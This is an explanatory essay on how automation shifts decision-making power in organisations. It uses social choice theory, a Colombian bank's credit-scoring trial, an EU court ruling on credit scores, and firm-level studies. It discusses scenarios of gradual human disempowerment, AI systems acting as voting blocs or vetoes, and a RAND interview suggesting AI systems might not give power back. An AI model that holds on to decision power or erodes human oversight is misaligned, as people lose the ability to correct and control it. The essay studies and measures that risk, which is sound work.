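# How automation changes who decides in organisations, and whether decisions can be returned to people

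## What does it mean to hold decisive influence in an organisation?

Most important decisions in an organisation involve more than one person. A committee votes, a manager signs what a specialist has drafted, or a board approves a plan that executives prepared. Automating part of such a process can change how many people it takes to settle a matter, how many of the deciders are human, and which options people see before they choose. Economists, lawyers and theorists of collective choice have ways of describing who holds influence in a group, and much of their work still applies when one of the participants is software. It is also relevant to whether an organisation that has handed decisions to an automated system can later return them to people.

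BancaMia is a for-profit bank in Colombia that lends to very small businesses. In October 2010 it made 20,119 loans through 143 branches, averaging less than 1,300 US dollars. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes how the bank decided on such loans. A loan officer visited the business and gathered figures by hand, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. The officer then took the application to a committee made up of the officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. The committee could approve the loan, change its amount or length, or reject it. If the members could not agree, they referred the file to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. In November 2010, eight branches began to try out a credit score, which estimated how likely the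 borrower was to default. The scoring model used only information that the officer would have collected anyway.

Who decides on a loan like this? The officer, the committee, the regional manager and the score all have some claim.

### Coalitions, vetoes and agendas

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, a *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever the others want. Suppose a BancaMia committee has four members and needs all four to agree, as its referral rule reads. For an ordinary loan, the four together are decisive because once they agree, the regional manager's opinion does not matter. Loans above eight million pesos went straight to the regional manager, who was a decisive coalition of one for those loans.

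A *minimal coalition* is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any one member leaves. The four-person committee is minimal, because three of its members cannot approve a loan without the fourth. The regional manager and the branch manager together are decisive for a large loan, but they are not a minimal coalition, because the regional manager can approve it alone. A minimal coalition therefore excludes anyone whose agreement is not needed. Whether anyone is indispensable depends on the decision rule. If a committee of three decided by majority, any two members would form a minimal coalition, and no single member would be indispensable.

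A person who belongs to every decisive coalition has a *veto*, meaning nothing can pass without that person. Under unanimity, all four committee members have one. At BancaMia, this veto let a lone objector stop the committee from approving a loan but not force a rejection, because the file then went up to the regional manager, who was free to grant it.

*Agenda control* is power over which options reach the deciders, or in what order. Loan officers at BancaMia had a great deal of it, because they chose which applications to bring to the committee and advised riskier borrowers to ask for less. This left the committee little to refuse. When it judged applications without a score, it spent an average of 4.68 minutes on each and rejected 0.3% of those on which it reached a decision. The bank discarded its information about applicants the officers had screened out, so it had no record of the loans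 the committee never considered. Headquarters also controlled part of the agenda, since it set the interest rates.

The officers largely decided whether the bank would lend, but the committee influenced how much. It changed the requested amount in 92% of the loans it approved, and the gap between the requested and approved amounts averaged 17% of the typical request.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

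Coalitions describe what the rules allow, but they do not cover the situation where everybody with a right to decide follows the advice of somebody who has none. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the standard account of this situation, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. They show how someone can have one without the other. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it, and top executives often approve what the divisions propose with little scrutiny.

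Their model has a superior, who may choose one of several projects or none, and a subordinate, who studies the projects and recommends one. The projects look identical to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior can study them herself, but that takes time. If she learns what they are worth, she picks her own favourite and does not need his advice. If she learns nothing, she does best to approve whatever the informed subordinate recommends, provided that their interests overlap enough for his favourite to be better for her, on average, than no project. She still has the right to overrule him in that case, but no good reason to use it.

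In symbols, let $E$ be the probability that the superior is informed and $e$ the probability that the subordinate is. Let $B$ be the value to her of her favourite project, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, the share of that value she can expect from his favourite. Before she subtracts the cost of her own study, she can expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The first term is the probability that she makes the decision herself as well as having the formal right to make it. The second, $(1-E)e$, is the probability that she approves what he proposes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a busy manager knows enough to decide one file in five and her analyst nine in ten. The analyst then controls 72% of the decisions and the manager 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough, and nothing goes ahead.

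The model also gives the superior's incentive to check. Her gain from a better chance of being informed is proportional to $(1-\alpha e)B$. That expression is three quarters of $B$ when $\alpha$ and $e$ are both 0.5, and less than a tenth of $B$ when both are 0.95. A superior therefore has least reason to check an adviser who is well informed and shares her aims, so that adviser ends up with the most control.

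Overload and urgency also reduce a superior's real authority. A superior with many subordinates can give less attention to each, and when a decision is urgent she investigates only cursorily or, if she trusts the subordinate enough, not at all. BancaMia's regional managers each supervised between 15 and 80 offices and judged the referred files without the officer present. A regional manager had all the formal authority over a large loan, but her real authority depended on what she could learn from the file.

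Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse his decision afterwards, though reversal causes some loss of its own. She will reverse it only when leaving it in place would cause a greater loss. If reversal becomes more damaging, she can keep the same formal right to reverse decisions but have reason to use it in fewer cases.

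Very little of this argument depends on the subordinate being a person. It requires a source of recommendations that draws on information the superior lacks and is good enough that following it is better than doing nothing. A scoring system can meet both conditions, so it can hold real authority without a seat on the committee, a signature, legal standing or any right to decide.

Part of the theory does not apply to software. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, which gives the superior a reason not to check him too closely. Software has no initiative to discourage, so checking it closely takes only the manager's time. The conflict of interest also takes a different form. With software, $\alpha$ can be low even though nobody is pursuing a private benefit, because a score may predict the wrong thing, such as late payment in the first year when the bank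 cares about profit over the life of the customer.

### Two credit scores

The distinction came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in a German dispute. SCHUFA is a private company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual contractual decisions, which was correct as a description of formal authority.

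In the ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU looked at control instead. The judges held that when a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. They relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally could not. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, pointed out that the conclusion that a score is a decision rests on a finding of fact about how banks behave. In terms of coalitions, a low score was a veto in practice, because it almost always stopped the loan, whoever had to approve it under the bank's rules.

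At BancaMia, by contrast, the score moved influence down from the regional managers to the branches. Paravisini and Schoar randomly assigned applications to three groups. Committees saw no score in the first group, saw it from the start in the second, and in the third had to reach a provisional decision first, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards. When committees had the score, the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%, which meant fewer referrals and fewer second visits.

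Results from the group with provisional decisions suggest that this was not deference to the score. Three quarters of the group's improvement came before anyone had seen the score, and the committees almost never changed their minds afterwards. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by giving members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew, although they could not determine exactly how. So an automated system can move influence from some people to others while holding hardly any itself. Defaults also fell and loans became more profitable, compared with similar branches that had no scores.

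### Three routes

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposes ways to measure deciding groups. It also distinguishes three ways automation can shift influence away from people.

- *Human disenfranchisement* is the removal of people from the group that decides. BancaMia would have done this if it had approved every application above a certain score without a meeting.
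- *AI enfranchisement* is the entry of an automated system into that group. The bank could have kept every committee member and added a rule that no loan goes ahead below a certain score. Nobody would have lost a seat, yet the system would have had a veto.
- *AI agenda control* leaves the choice with people and lets a system shape what they choose from, for example by selecting the businesses that loan officers visit.

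One change can follow two routes at once, as when a bank replaces a credit specialist with a model whose approval the committee needs. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), considers agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people do not know about the options a system has excluded. Human gatekeepers can have the same effect, as BancaMia's discarded files show, but a single system could apply the same filter in all 143 branches.

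### Why it may matter that organisations need people

Much of the present concern goes back to an argument about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) claims that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though not automatically. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them at least somewhat willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI systems come to do the work, institutions will depend less on people and may drift away from what people want, even if no AI system seizes power.

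The same reasoning applies to a single firm. Owners and executives need staff to carry out their plans, and staff can object, interpret instructions sensibly, refuse them or leave. Anyone the firm cannot do without has, in effect, a small veto over what it does. If software replaces those people, their vetoes disappear, even if the company's charter and directors stay the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process, because firms that insist on strict human oversight may fall behind rivals that cede control. They also expect firms to stop investing in human skills they plan to automate, which would leave fewer people able to take the work back.

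This argument is a chain of conditional claims, and several are open to doubt. It assumes that AI will become a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work, and that firms will lose out in the market if they keep human oversight. But a firm whose reviewers catch expensive mistakes should gain from keeping them. Staff have also often been a weak restraint on their companies. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and culture, which companies full of people carried out. A defender of the argument can accept these objections for any one firm and still worry about the combined effect of many decisions to delegate. Boudreaux says in the RAND interview that each such decision may be reasonable, yet thousands or millions of them may add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding.

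Whether this is happening is an empirical question, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. The fraction is worth measuring, but it depends heavily on what counts as making a decision. SCHUFA maintained that it decided nothing by producing scores, but under the CJEU's test a score counted as a decision whenever a lender drew strongly on it.

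Counting how often people overrule a recommendation would get closer to measuring real authority, as Aghion and Tirole suggested in 1997. They warned that the count needs a correction for self-censorship, because subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. BancaMia's rejection rate of 0.3% has this problem. The committees may have been deferring to their loan officers, or the officers may have known what the committees would accept and not put the other applicants forward.

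## How can the size and human share of a deciding group be measured?

Moon and Boudreaux ask which groups could settle a matter if their members agreed, how large those groups are and who belongs to them, rather than counting how often people refuse a proposal. Boudreaux told RAND that he and Moon modelled groups of human deciders with social choice theory, added AI systems, and looked at how each small change affected these decisive coalitions.

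The summary of their model names three measures. Standard definitions from social choice theory are enough to calculate all three for a small committee.

- The *distribution of decisive coalitions* is the pattern of which groups can settle which matters.
- *Minimal coalition size* is the number of members in a minimal coalition.
- The *composition of minimal coalitions* is who those members are. The *human share*, the proportion of them who are people, turns composition into a number.

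### A committee of five

Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority. A proposal needs three votes to pass, so every group of exactly three members is a minimal coalition. There are $\binom{5}{3}=10$ such groups, each with a human share of 100% because every member is a person.

Now two of the people leave, and two AI systems that vote independently of each other take their seats. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three. One contains all three remaining people. Six contain two people and one system, because there are three pairs of people and either system can join each pair. The last three contain one person and both systems. The average human share is

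$$\frac{1\times 1+6\times\tfrac{2}{3}+3\times\tfrac{1}{3}}{10}=0.6.$$

The number and size of the minimal coalitions have not changed. But people used to have ten ways to pass a proposal without a system's vote, and now they have one, which requires all three of them to agree.

People also hold 60% of the seats. The two figures always match when every vote counts equally, because each member then belongs to the same number of minimal coalitions (six of the ten in this case). For an ordinary majority vote, an organisation could therefore calculate the people's share of the seats without listing the coalitions.

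Human share becomes more informative when members have unequal powers. Suppose all five people stay, but the committee adopts a rule that nothing passes without a system's approval. A minimal coalition is now any three people plus the system. The human share is 75%, although people hold five of the six seats, and no group of people can pass anything without the system. Minimal coalition size has risen from three to four, which shows that a larger deciding group does not always mean influence is more widely shared.

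If two people leave and nobody replaces them, the human share instead stays at 100% while the minimal coalitions shrink to two members. In this example, then, a change in size shows human disenfranchisement, and a change in the human share shows AI enfranchisement. Agenda control changes neither number if the analyst looks only at votes on the options that reach the committee.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Average human share | Minimal coalitions with people only |
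|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, majority | 10 | 3 | 100% | 10 |
| Three people and two independent systems, majority | 10 | 3 | 60% | 1 |
| Three people, majority | 3 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| Five people by majority, plus a system with a veto | 10 | 4 | 75% | 0 |
| Five people, unanimity | 1 | 5 | 100% | 1 |

These counts are for passing a proposal. Blocking one can take a different group, so it needs a separate count. On the committee where the system has a veto, any three people can block a proposal, but the system can block one alone, so the smallest blocking coalition has one member and a human share of zero. A low SCHUFA score worked roughly like this veto, and counting only the groups that could approve a loan would have understated its effect.

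### Why consistency favours a single coalition

Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". Every decision then requires the agreement of the same members and nobody else's. Social choice theorists have long known this pattern, which they derive from demands for consistency, without reference to automation.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn the members' rankings of some options into a ranking for the group. He wanted a procedure to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

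- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
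- *Nondictatorship.* There is no member whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five when there are more than two options.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses decisive coalitions in its proof. A coalition is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all the coalition's members do. Suppose any two of three people are decisive, as under majority rule. Person 1 ranks three options A, B, C, from best to worst. Person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Persons 1 and 3 rank A above B, and persons 1 and 2 rank B above C, so the group does too. To avoid a cycle, the group must also rank A above C.

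But only person 1 wants A above C. Under majority rule the other two win that vote, and the group's ranking becomes circular. If circular rankings are forbidden, the group must rank A above C, as person 1 does, and by independence it must do so whenever the members split this way over A and C. A further step in the proof extends person 1's power to every pair of options. So if persons 1 and 3 are decisive together, and persons 1 and 2 are too, then person 1, the only member of both pairs, must be decisive alone.

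By the same reasoning, the members shared by any two decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition. Repeating this step leaves one smallest decisive coalition, which is contained in all the others. *Arrovian juntas*, a mathematical paper on such groups, shows that every member of this smallest coalition has a veto.

The smallest deciding coalition cannot have two members. If both members rank B above C, the group does too. If they disagree about A and B, and about A and C, the group can only treat both pairs as ties, because each member has a veto. But in a proper ranking, if A ties with both B and C, then B ties with C, which contradicts the group's ranking of B above C. A similar argument rules out larger coalitions, so the smallest one has a single member, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

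If a group drops the requirement about ties, so that A can tie with both B and C while B still beats C, the smallest coalition can have several members. Gibbard (2014) proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* that every procedure that meets the remaining conditions is a *liberum veto* oligarchy. A unique set of members carries any issue on which they all agree, and the group is indifferent on any issue that divides them. A dictatorship is then an oligarchy with one member, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

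Relaxing a different condition gives a similar result. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) weakens independence but still requires both preferences and ties to be fully consistent. With at least four options and a finite number of voters, there is again a group of members with vetoes. More generally, *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* analyses how each consistency requirement on a group's ranking constrains its decisive coalitions.

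In form, Gibbard's oligarchy is the same thing as Moon and Boudreaux's end state. A committee of people could therefore reach that state without any software, by insisting on a ranking that is always consistent. Most committees avoid it in one of three ways:

- They vote only on whether to approve or reject, and Arrow's theorem needs at least three options.
- They face a narrower range of preferences than Arrow allowed for. If every member of a loan committee wants an amount as close as possible to some figure of their own, majority voting on amounts produces no circles.
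- They accept an occasional circle. The order of voting can then determine the winner, which gives influence to whoever sets the agenda.

Arrow's and Gibbard's theorems describe the form that extreme concentration of decisions takes and identify one pressure towards it, the demand for consistency. They do not predict that automation will concentrate decisions. A single scoring system meets the demand for consistency because scores cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. An organisation that adopts a score for this reason and always follows it has made the score a dictator in the technical sense.

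### Unanimity and the end state

The last row of the table shows a problem with using the end state as a warning sign. Five people who decide everything by unanimity fit the description exactly, because they are a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. But each of them can stop any plan, so few people would call this a loss of human agency.

Moon and Boudreaux can reply that an analyst should read the number of coalitions together with their size and human share. A single coalition of five people and a single coalition of one AI system give the same count, but the first has five members and is 100% human, while the second has one member and no humans. The words "for all choices" also matter, because the end state requires the same coalition to control every kind of decision. A unanimous committee that handled only ordinary loans, as at BancaMia, would not meet that condition,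 since other people would still decide large loans and interest rates. The warning sign is therefore the same members appearing in the minimal coalitions for more and more kinds of decision.

This reply works for clear cases, but some combinations are still hard to interpret. Under a unanimity rule with four people and one system, the only minimal coalition has all five members and a human share of 80%. The system can block every proposal despite this high human share. It would help to record whether any group of people can still pass a proposal by themselves, as the last column of the table does.

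Counting coalitions at one moment also doesn't measure how easily they could change later. The count therefore can't show that the end state is irreversible, although the summary of the model treats it that way. For example, the sole owner of a small firm is a coalition of one, decisive for every choice the firm makes, yet owners often sell their firms or take on partners.

Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons to expect that AI systems would be harder to displace: the systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing systems from so many processes would be costly and complex. These are claims about organisations and people, so they need evidence from outside the mathematics. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess separately whether they could restore human decision-making.

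### Copies that vote together

Two copies of the same model, given the same file and instructions, may well vote the same way every time. The analysis so far has assumed that the AI systems on the committee vote independently. If they always vote together, they form a bloc with two votes, while the three people have one vote each. A proposal still needs three votes to pass, so the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to four: the bloc with any one of the three people, or all three people together.

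The human share here depends on how the analyst counts the bloc. If the analyst counts seats, each coalition that includes the bloc has one person in three seats, and the average human share over the four coalitions is 50%. If the analyst counts the bloc as one member, those coalitions are half human and the average is 62.5%. The second average is higher than the 60% for two independent systems, even though people's position is worse.

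Two older measures, the voting-power indices, handle blocs better because they count how often each member's vote decides the outcome. One of them, the Banzhaf index, counts a member's *swings*, which are the coalitions that can pass a proposal with that member but not without.

- The bloc has a swing when one or two people join it. There are three ways to choose one person and three ways to choose two, so it has six swings. If all three people join, they could have passed the proposal anyway.
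- Each person has a swing with the bloc alone, and another with the two other people alone. That is two swings each and six in all.

The bloc therefore has six of the twelve swings, or half the voting power, with 40% of the seats. Each person has a sixth.

In Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's index, the members join a coalition one at a time. The *pivotal* member is the one whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes. Four members (the bloc and the three people) can arrive in 24 different orders. The bloc is pivotal whenever it comes second or third, because one or two people have already joined. That is 12 of the 24 orders, so the bloc again has half the power. Each person is pivotal in four orders and so has a sixth of the power.

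With a third copy, the bloc has three votes and decides alone. It is the only minimal coalition, so the two remaining people have no voting power. As the copies go from one seat to two to three, their share of the power rises from 20% to 50% to 100%. Independent systems with the same seats would together have 20%, 40% and 60%.

On any committee with an odd number $n$ of seats that decides by majority, a bloc of $k$ copies has a Shapley–Shubik share of

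$$\frac{k}{n-k+1}$$

until it has a majority by itself. On a board of nine, four copies hold 44% of the seats and two thirds of the voting power. Moon and Boudreaux say that their measures can detect this kind of acceleration, in which each further step shifts more influence than the last. They can do so only if the analyst knows which systems vote together.

The two indices can give different results. For the committee of five people and a system with a veto, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the system 50% of the power and the Banzhaf index gives it 35%. They differ because the Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every possible coalition, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives equal weight to every order in which members could join. An organisation that reports voting power should therefore use the same index each time, or a change of method could look like a shift of influence.

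### How far votes are independent

Both indices still rest on an assumption about how members vote. The Banzhaf index treats each member's vote as an independent toss of a fair coin. BancaMia's rules show how poorly this assumption can fit a real committee. Suppose that every disagreement among the four committee members sent an ordinary loan up to the regional manager. A loan could then pass with all four members in favour, or with the manager and any one member. The manager would have 14 of the 22 swings, or 64% of the power. But four people tossing coins would all agree on only one file in eight, and the manager would decide the other seven. The real committee members had read the same file and heard from the same loan officer, so they had far more reason to agree than people voting at random. The manager's actual influence depended on how often the committee split, which the index doesn't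 measure.

One response is to give up on the indices and use records of actual votes. For the committee of three people and two systems, a useful question is how often the majority of the people loses. Suppose each member is equally likely to vote either way and the people vote independently. They then split two against one in three quarters of cases, and the two lose if both systems side with the third person. If $a$ is the proportion of cases in which the two systems vote alike, the people's majority loses in

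$$\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{a}{2}=\frac{3a}{8}$$

of all cases. For independent systems, $a$ is one half and the people's majority loses 19% of the time. For exact copies $a$ is 1, and it loses 37.5% of the time. Two systems that agree in 90% of cases come to 34%, which is much closer to the figure for copies.

An organisation can calculate $a$ from its own records, but a high value does not prove that the systems depend on each other. Two good specialists also agree on most files, because most files are easy. Agreement on files that both systems got wrong would be stronger evidence of dependence.

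Buying systems from different suppliers should reduce the problem. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. This probably helps less if the suppliers trained their models on largely the same data.

A fair comparison has to allow for people forming blocs too. If the three people on the committee agreed to vote together, the two copies would have no power. The copies' advantage therefore depends on the people being divided. But people have to arrange and maintain an agreement to vote together, whereas identical systems can do it without one.

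### Using AI without losing influence

Many proposals for tracking how people lose influence to AI measure how widely people use it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that this doesn't distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write their code, they may just be getting more done. Boudreaux, for example, told RAND that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could.

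The objection is a good one against measures of adoption, but it is weaker against Moon and Boudreaux's measures, which do not count AI use. If five committee members all consult an AI system before they vote and then decide for themselves, the human share is still 100%, as it should be.

However, the human share is also 100% if all five vote as the system recommends without reading the file. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the measures capture formal authority if the analyst takes the coalitions from the written rules. To capture real authority, the analyst has to find out whose agreement affects the decision in practice.

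A member of a group can always be on the winning side without influencing the decision, so records of who wins are not enough to establish who decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever is sitting nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, whatever Zelig strictly prefers always wins, because his neighbour prefers it too. Arrow's definition makes Zelig a dictator, even though he only follows his neighbour. An AI system that had learned to predict what a committee wants would look the same in the records, because it would almost never be overruled despite having no influence.

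Researchers can distinguish the two explanations in cases where the system's recommendation conflicts with what people would otherwise have chosen. One way to create such cases, suggested in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is to send human overseers examples that they ought to flag and see whether they do. A reader replied that this would probably catch many failures, but mainly those that testers expect and can easily test for. It would miss failures that come from the organisation's incentives, such as when staff notice a problem but do nothing because they worry about liability. The post also suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and asking how well they can predict what a system will do. Boudreaux's list of trends to follow includes how often people override a system, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system's authority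 covers.

It is also uncertain whose vote an AI system casts. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter doubted that people would lose control in the way it describes if each AI system did what its designers intended, at little extra cost. The commenter worried more that some people would use AI to gain power over others. Another reader of the paper also thought power was more likely to end up concentrated, in some humans or in AI systems with their own aims, than to be lost by people altogether.

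A human share of zero therefore doesn't always mean that no person decides. Suppose an executive writes the instructions for the three copies that hold a majority on the committee of five, and can change them at any time. The only minimal coalition contains no people, but the executive decides. The measures would show influence moving from people to AI, although the other two committee members have actually lost their influence to an executive who has no seat. To tell the two situations apart, an organisation would have to record who can change each system's instructions or switch it off, and count that person as the holder of the system's votes for as long as they actually have that control.

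## Has automation reduced the number of people who decide?

To calculate minimal coalition size, a researcher needs a record of whose agreement each decision required. Economists who study large numbers of firms rarely have one. They usually ask whether a firm makes certain decisions on the shop floor, in the plant manager's office or at headquarters. From the answers they can tell whether authority moved up or down after the firm adopted a technology, but they can't tell as easily how many people shared that authority before and after.

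### Learning the answer or asking a manager

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, start from a theory of why firms have managers. A factory worker can learn to solve a problem, which requires training, or ask a manager, which takes the manager's time. In this theory, the firm spends least when workers learn to solve the common problems and managers deal with the exceptions.

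How much workers should learn depends on the price of learning and the price of asking. Put all the problems in a list, the most common first, and let $z$ be the fraction of the list that workers learn. Let $f(z)$ be how often the problem at that point comes up, $a$ the cost of learning the whole list, $h$ the manager's time that each question takes, and $M$ the full cost of a manager. Workers should go on learning until

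$$f(z)\,h\,M = a.$$

The left side is what the firm saves in managers' time when a worker learns the next problem, and the right side is the cost of learning it. Problems further down the list are rarer, so learning each one saves less. Workers should go further down the list and decide more for themselves if learning becomes cheaper, but stop earlier and ask more often if asking does.

Suppose, for example, that $f(z)=2(1-z)$ and that $hM$ initially equals $a$. Workers then learn half the list and can handle 75% of the problems that come up. That share rises to 86% if learning becomes a quarter cheaper, and falls to 56% if asking does instead.

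Bloom and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a nurse and an ambassador. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because information is easy to look up. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace, but now rarely make major decisions because they can easily ask their governments. The same reasoning applies to a plant manager and a corporate headquarters.

This theory assumes that easily obtained information reaches the person lower down, but it can reach headquarters too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior makes the decision herself whenever she knows enough. Suppose the busy manager in the earlier example gets a system that lets her know enough about three in five files, up from one in five. Her analyst is as well informed as before, but the share of decisions he controls falls from 72% to 36%. The same data can therefore move decisions up or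 down the hierarchy, depending on whose knowledge they improve.

### Where authority went

Bloom and colleagues tested their theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers then matched the answers with a commercial database of the software each firm used. They treated enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a firm's data on orders, stocks, production and finance in one system, as a technology that makes information easier to obtain, and intranets, which link a firm's sites, as one that makes communication easier.

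The results fitted the theory. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP, by about 0.19 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ), and less in firms with intranets, by about the same amount. Shop-floor workers with design and manufacturing software were more likely to control their own pace and tasks.

These effects are modest. About a third of the firms had ERP, and a rise of 20 percentage points in that share would be associated with an increase of 0.038 standard deviations in average autonomy. Bloom and colleagues consider this substantial because they would expect a similar change if the share of graduates in the workforce rose by 38%.

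The correlation between ERP and plant managers' autonomy could also arise because firms that already trusted their plant managers were more likely to buy ERP. To check, the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, is based. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had less autonomy. This supports a causal effect, but its size is less certain than its direction, because one version of the estimate was about ten times as large as the simple correlation and had a wide margin of error.

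Later evidence from the United States suggests the opposite. Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, used confidential census data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants to study predictive analytics, which is software that forecasts such things as demand, defects and staffing needs from past data. Plants that used it more left fewer decisions to local managers and spent less on managers' pay. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, headquarters took more control over hiring, promotion, pay, advertising, prices and the range of products. Labro explains there that the data replace the private knowledge that used to give the plant manager an advantage.

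Firms that already planned to centralise might have bought the software for that purpose. An earlier version of the study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, addressed this by examining increases in the government's demand for data, which firms did not choose, and found that the results still held.

ERP and predictive analytics both make information easier to get, so it is surprising that they were associated with opposite changes in who decides. One possible reason is that headquarters can read a forecast as easily as the plant manager can, because it is a number. Another is that communication had become easier by the time of the census data, which cover 2010 and 2015. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

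Analytics can also go with decentralisation. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found that Swiss organisations that analyse data about their own staff left more decisions, both operational and strategic, to lower levels than comparable organisations without such analysis. One explanation he considers is that superiors who can see what subordinates do have less to fear from delegating to them. However, he could adjust only for the differences between organisations that he could measure, so the result may partly reflect that decentralised organisations are more likely to adopt these tools.

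Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes a mathematical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that uses no data from firms. In the model, centralised firms automate divisions that face uncertainty, such as product development, so that executives depend less on what middle managers know, while decentralised firms automate stable, routine work. As automation becomes more plentiful, both kinds of firm tend to centralise, because more predictable operations leave lower-level managers with fewer decisions to make. Middle managers' reports to executives also become less informative, which can make the executives' decisions worse. The model could explain the pattern in the American plants, but it is not evidence that the pattern is common.

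The studies don't support a general rule that automation centralises authority. The American census study is the largest and covers the software closest to current AI systems, so it deserves more weight than the 2006 survey. But the Swiss results are newer and show that firms can use similar tools without taking decisions away from lower levels.

### More staff and fewer managers

Canada makes few industrial robots, so its customs records show which firms bought them. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) combined these records with tax data and a workplace survey that Statistics Canada ran from 2001 to 2006. A journal later published the research as *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021).

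Dixon compared firms that bought robots with similar firms and found that doubling a firm's stock of robots was associated with about 1% more employees and 5% fewer managers. Between 2001 and 2006, the number of managers fell by about half in workplaces with robots and by about 5% in the others. Firms did not seem to buy robots to cut managers, since robot investment was associated with a greater emphasis on quality and had no clear link with cutting labour costs. Dixon's explanation for the fall in managers is that robots make fewer mistakes than people and need less supervision.

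The survey also covered who normally decided on training and on the choice of production technology. When a firm had twice as many robots, ordinary employees were about five percentage points more likely to decide on training, and owners or headquarters were about five points more likely to choose the technology. Managers were less likely to make either decision. These are only two decisions, and welding robots don't give advice, so the results may not carry over to software that does. They do show that a firm can employ more people overall while having fewer managers to make decisions.

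It is less clear whether the total number of people who decide fell. Suppose a manager used to choose the training for a crew of ten, and each of the ten now chooses their own. Ten people now decide, but each decides alone, so the minimal coalition still has one member. If the crew instead has to agree on a common programme, the minimal coalition has grown from one to ten. A survey asking who "normally" decides would get the same answers in both cases.

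Bloom and colleagues' measure has a similar limitation. For hiring, new products and sales, they scored each plant from one, where headquarters made all the decisions, to five, where the plant manager had complete power, with joint decisions in between. A plant counted as more decentralised if it moved from one to three, which meant the plant manager had joined headquarters in deciding, or from three to five, which meant headquarters had dropped out. An average rise in the score could therefore mean that either more or fewer people were deciding.

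### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure on AI and staff numbers comes from a US Army targeting cell, a team that identifies possible targets, checks them and recommends which to strike. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2024 that, with AI-supported software, about 20 people in the cell could do work that had once taken some 2,000.

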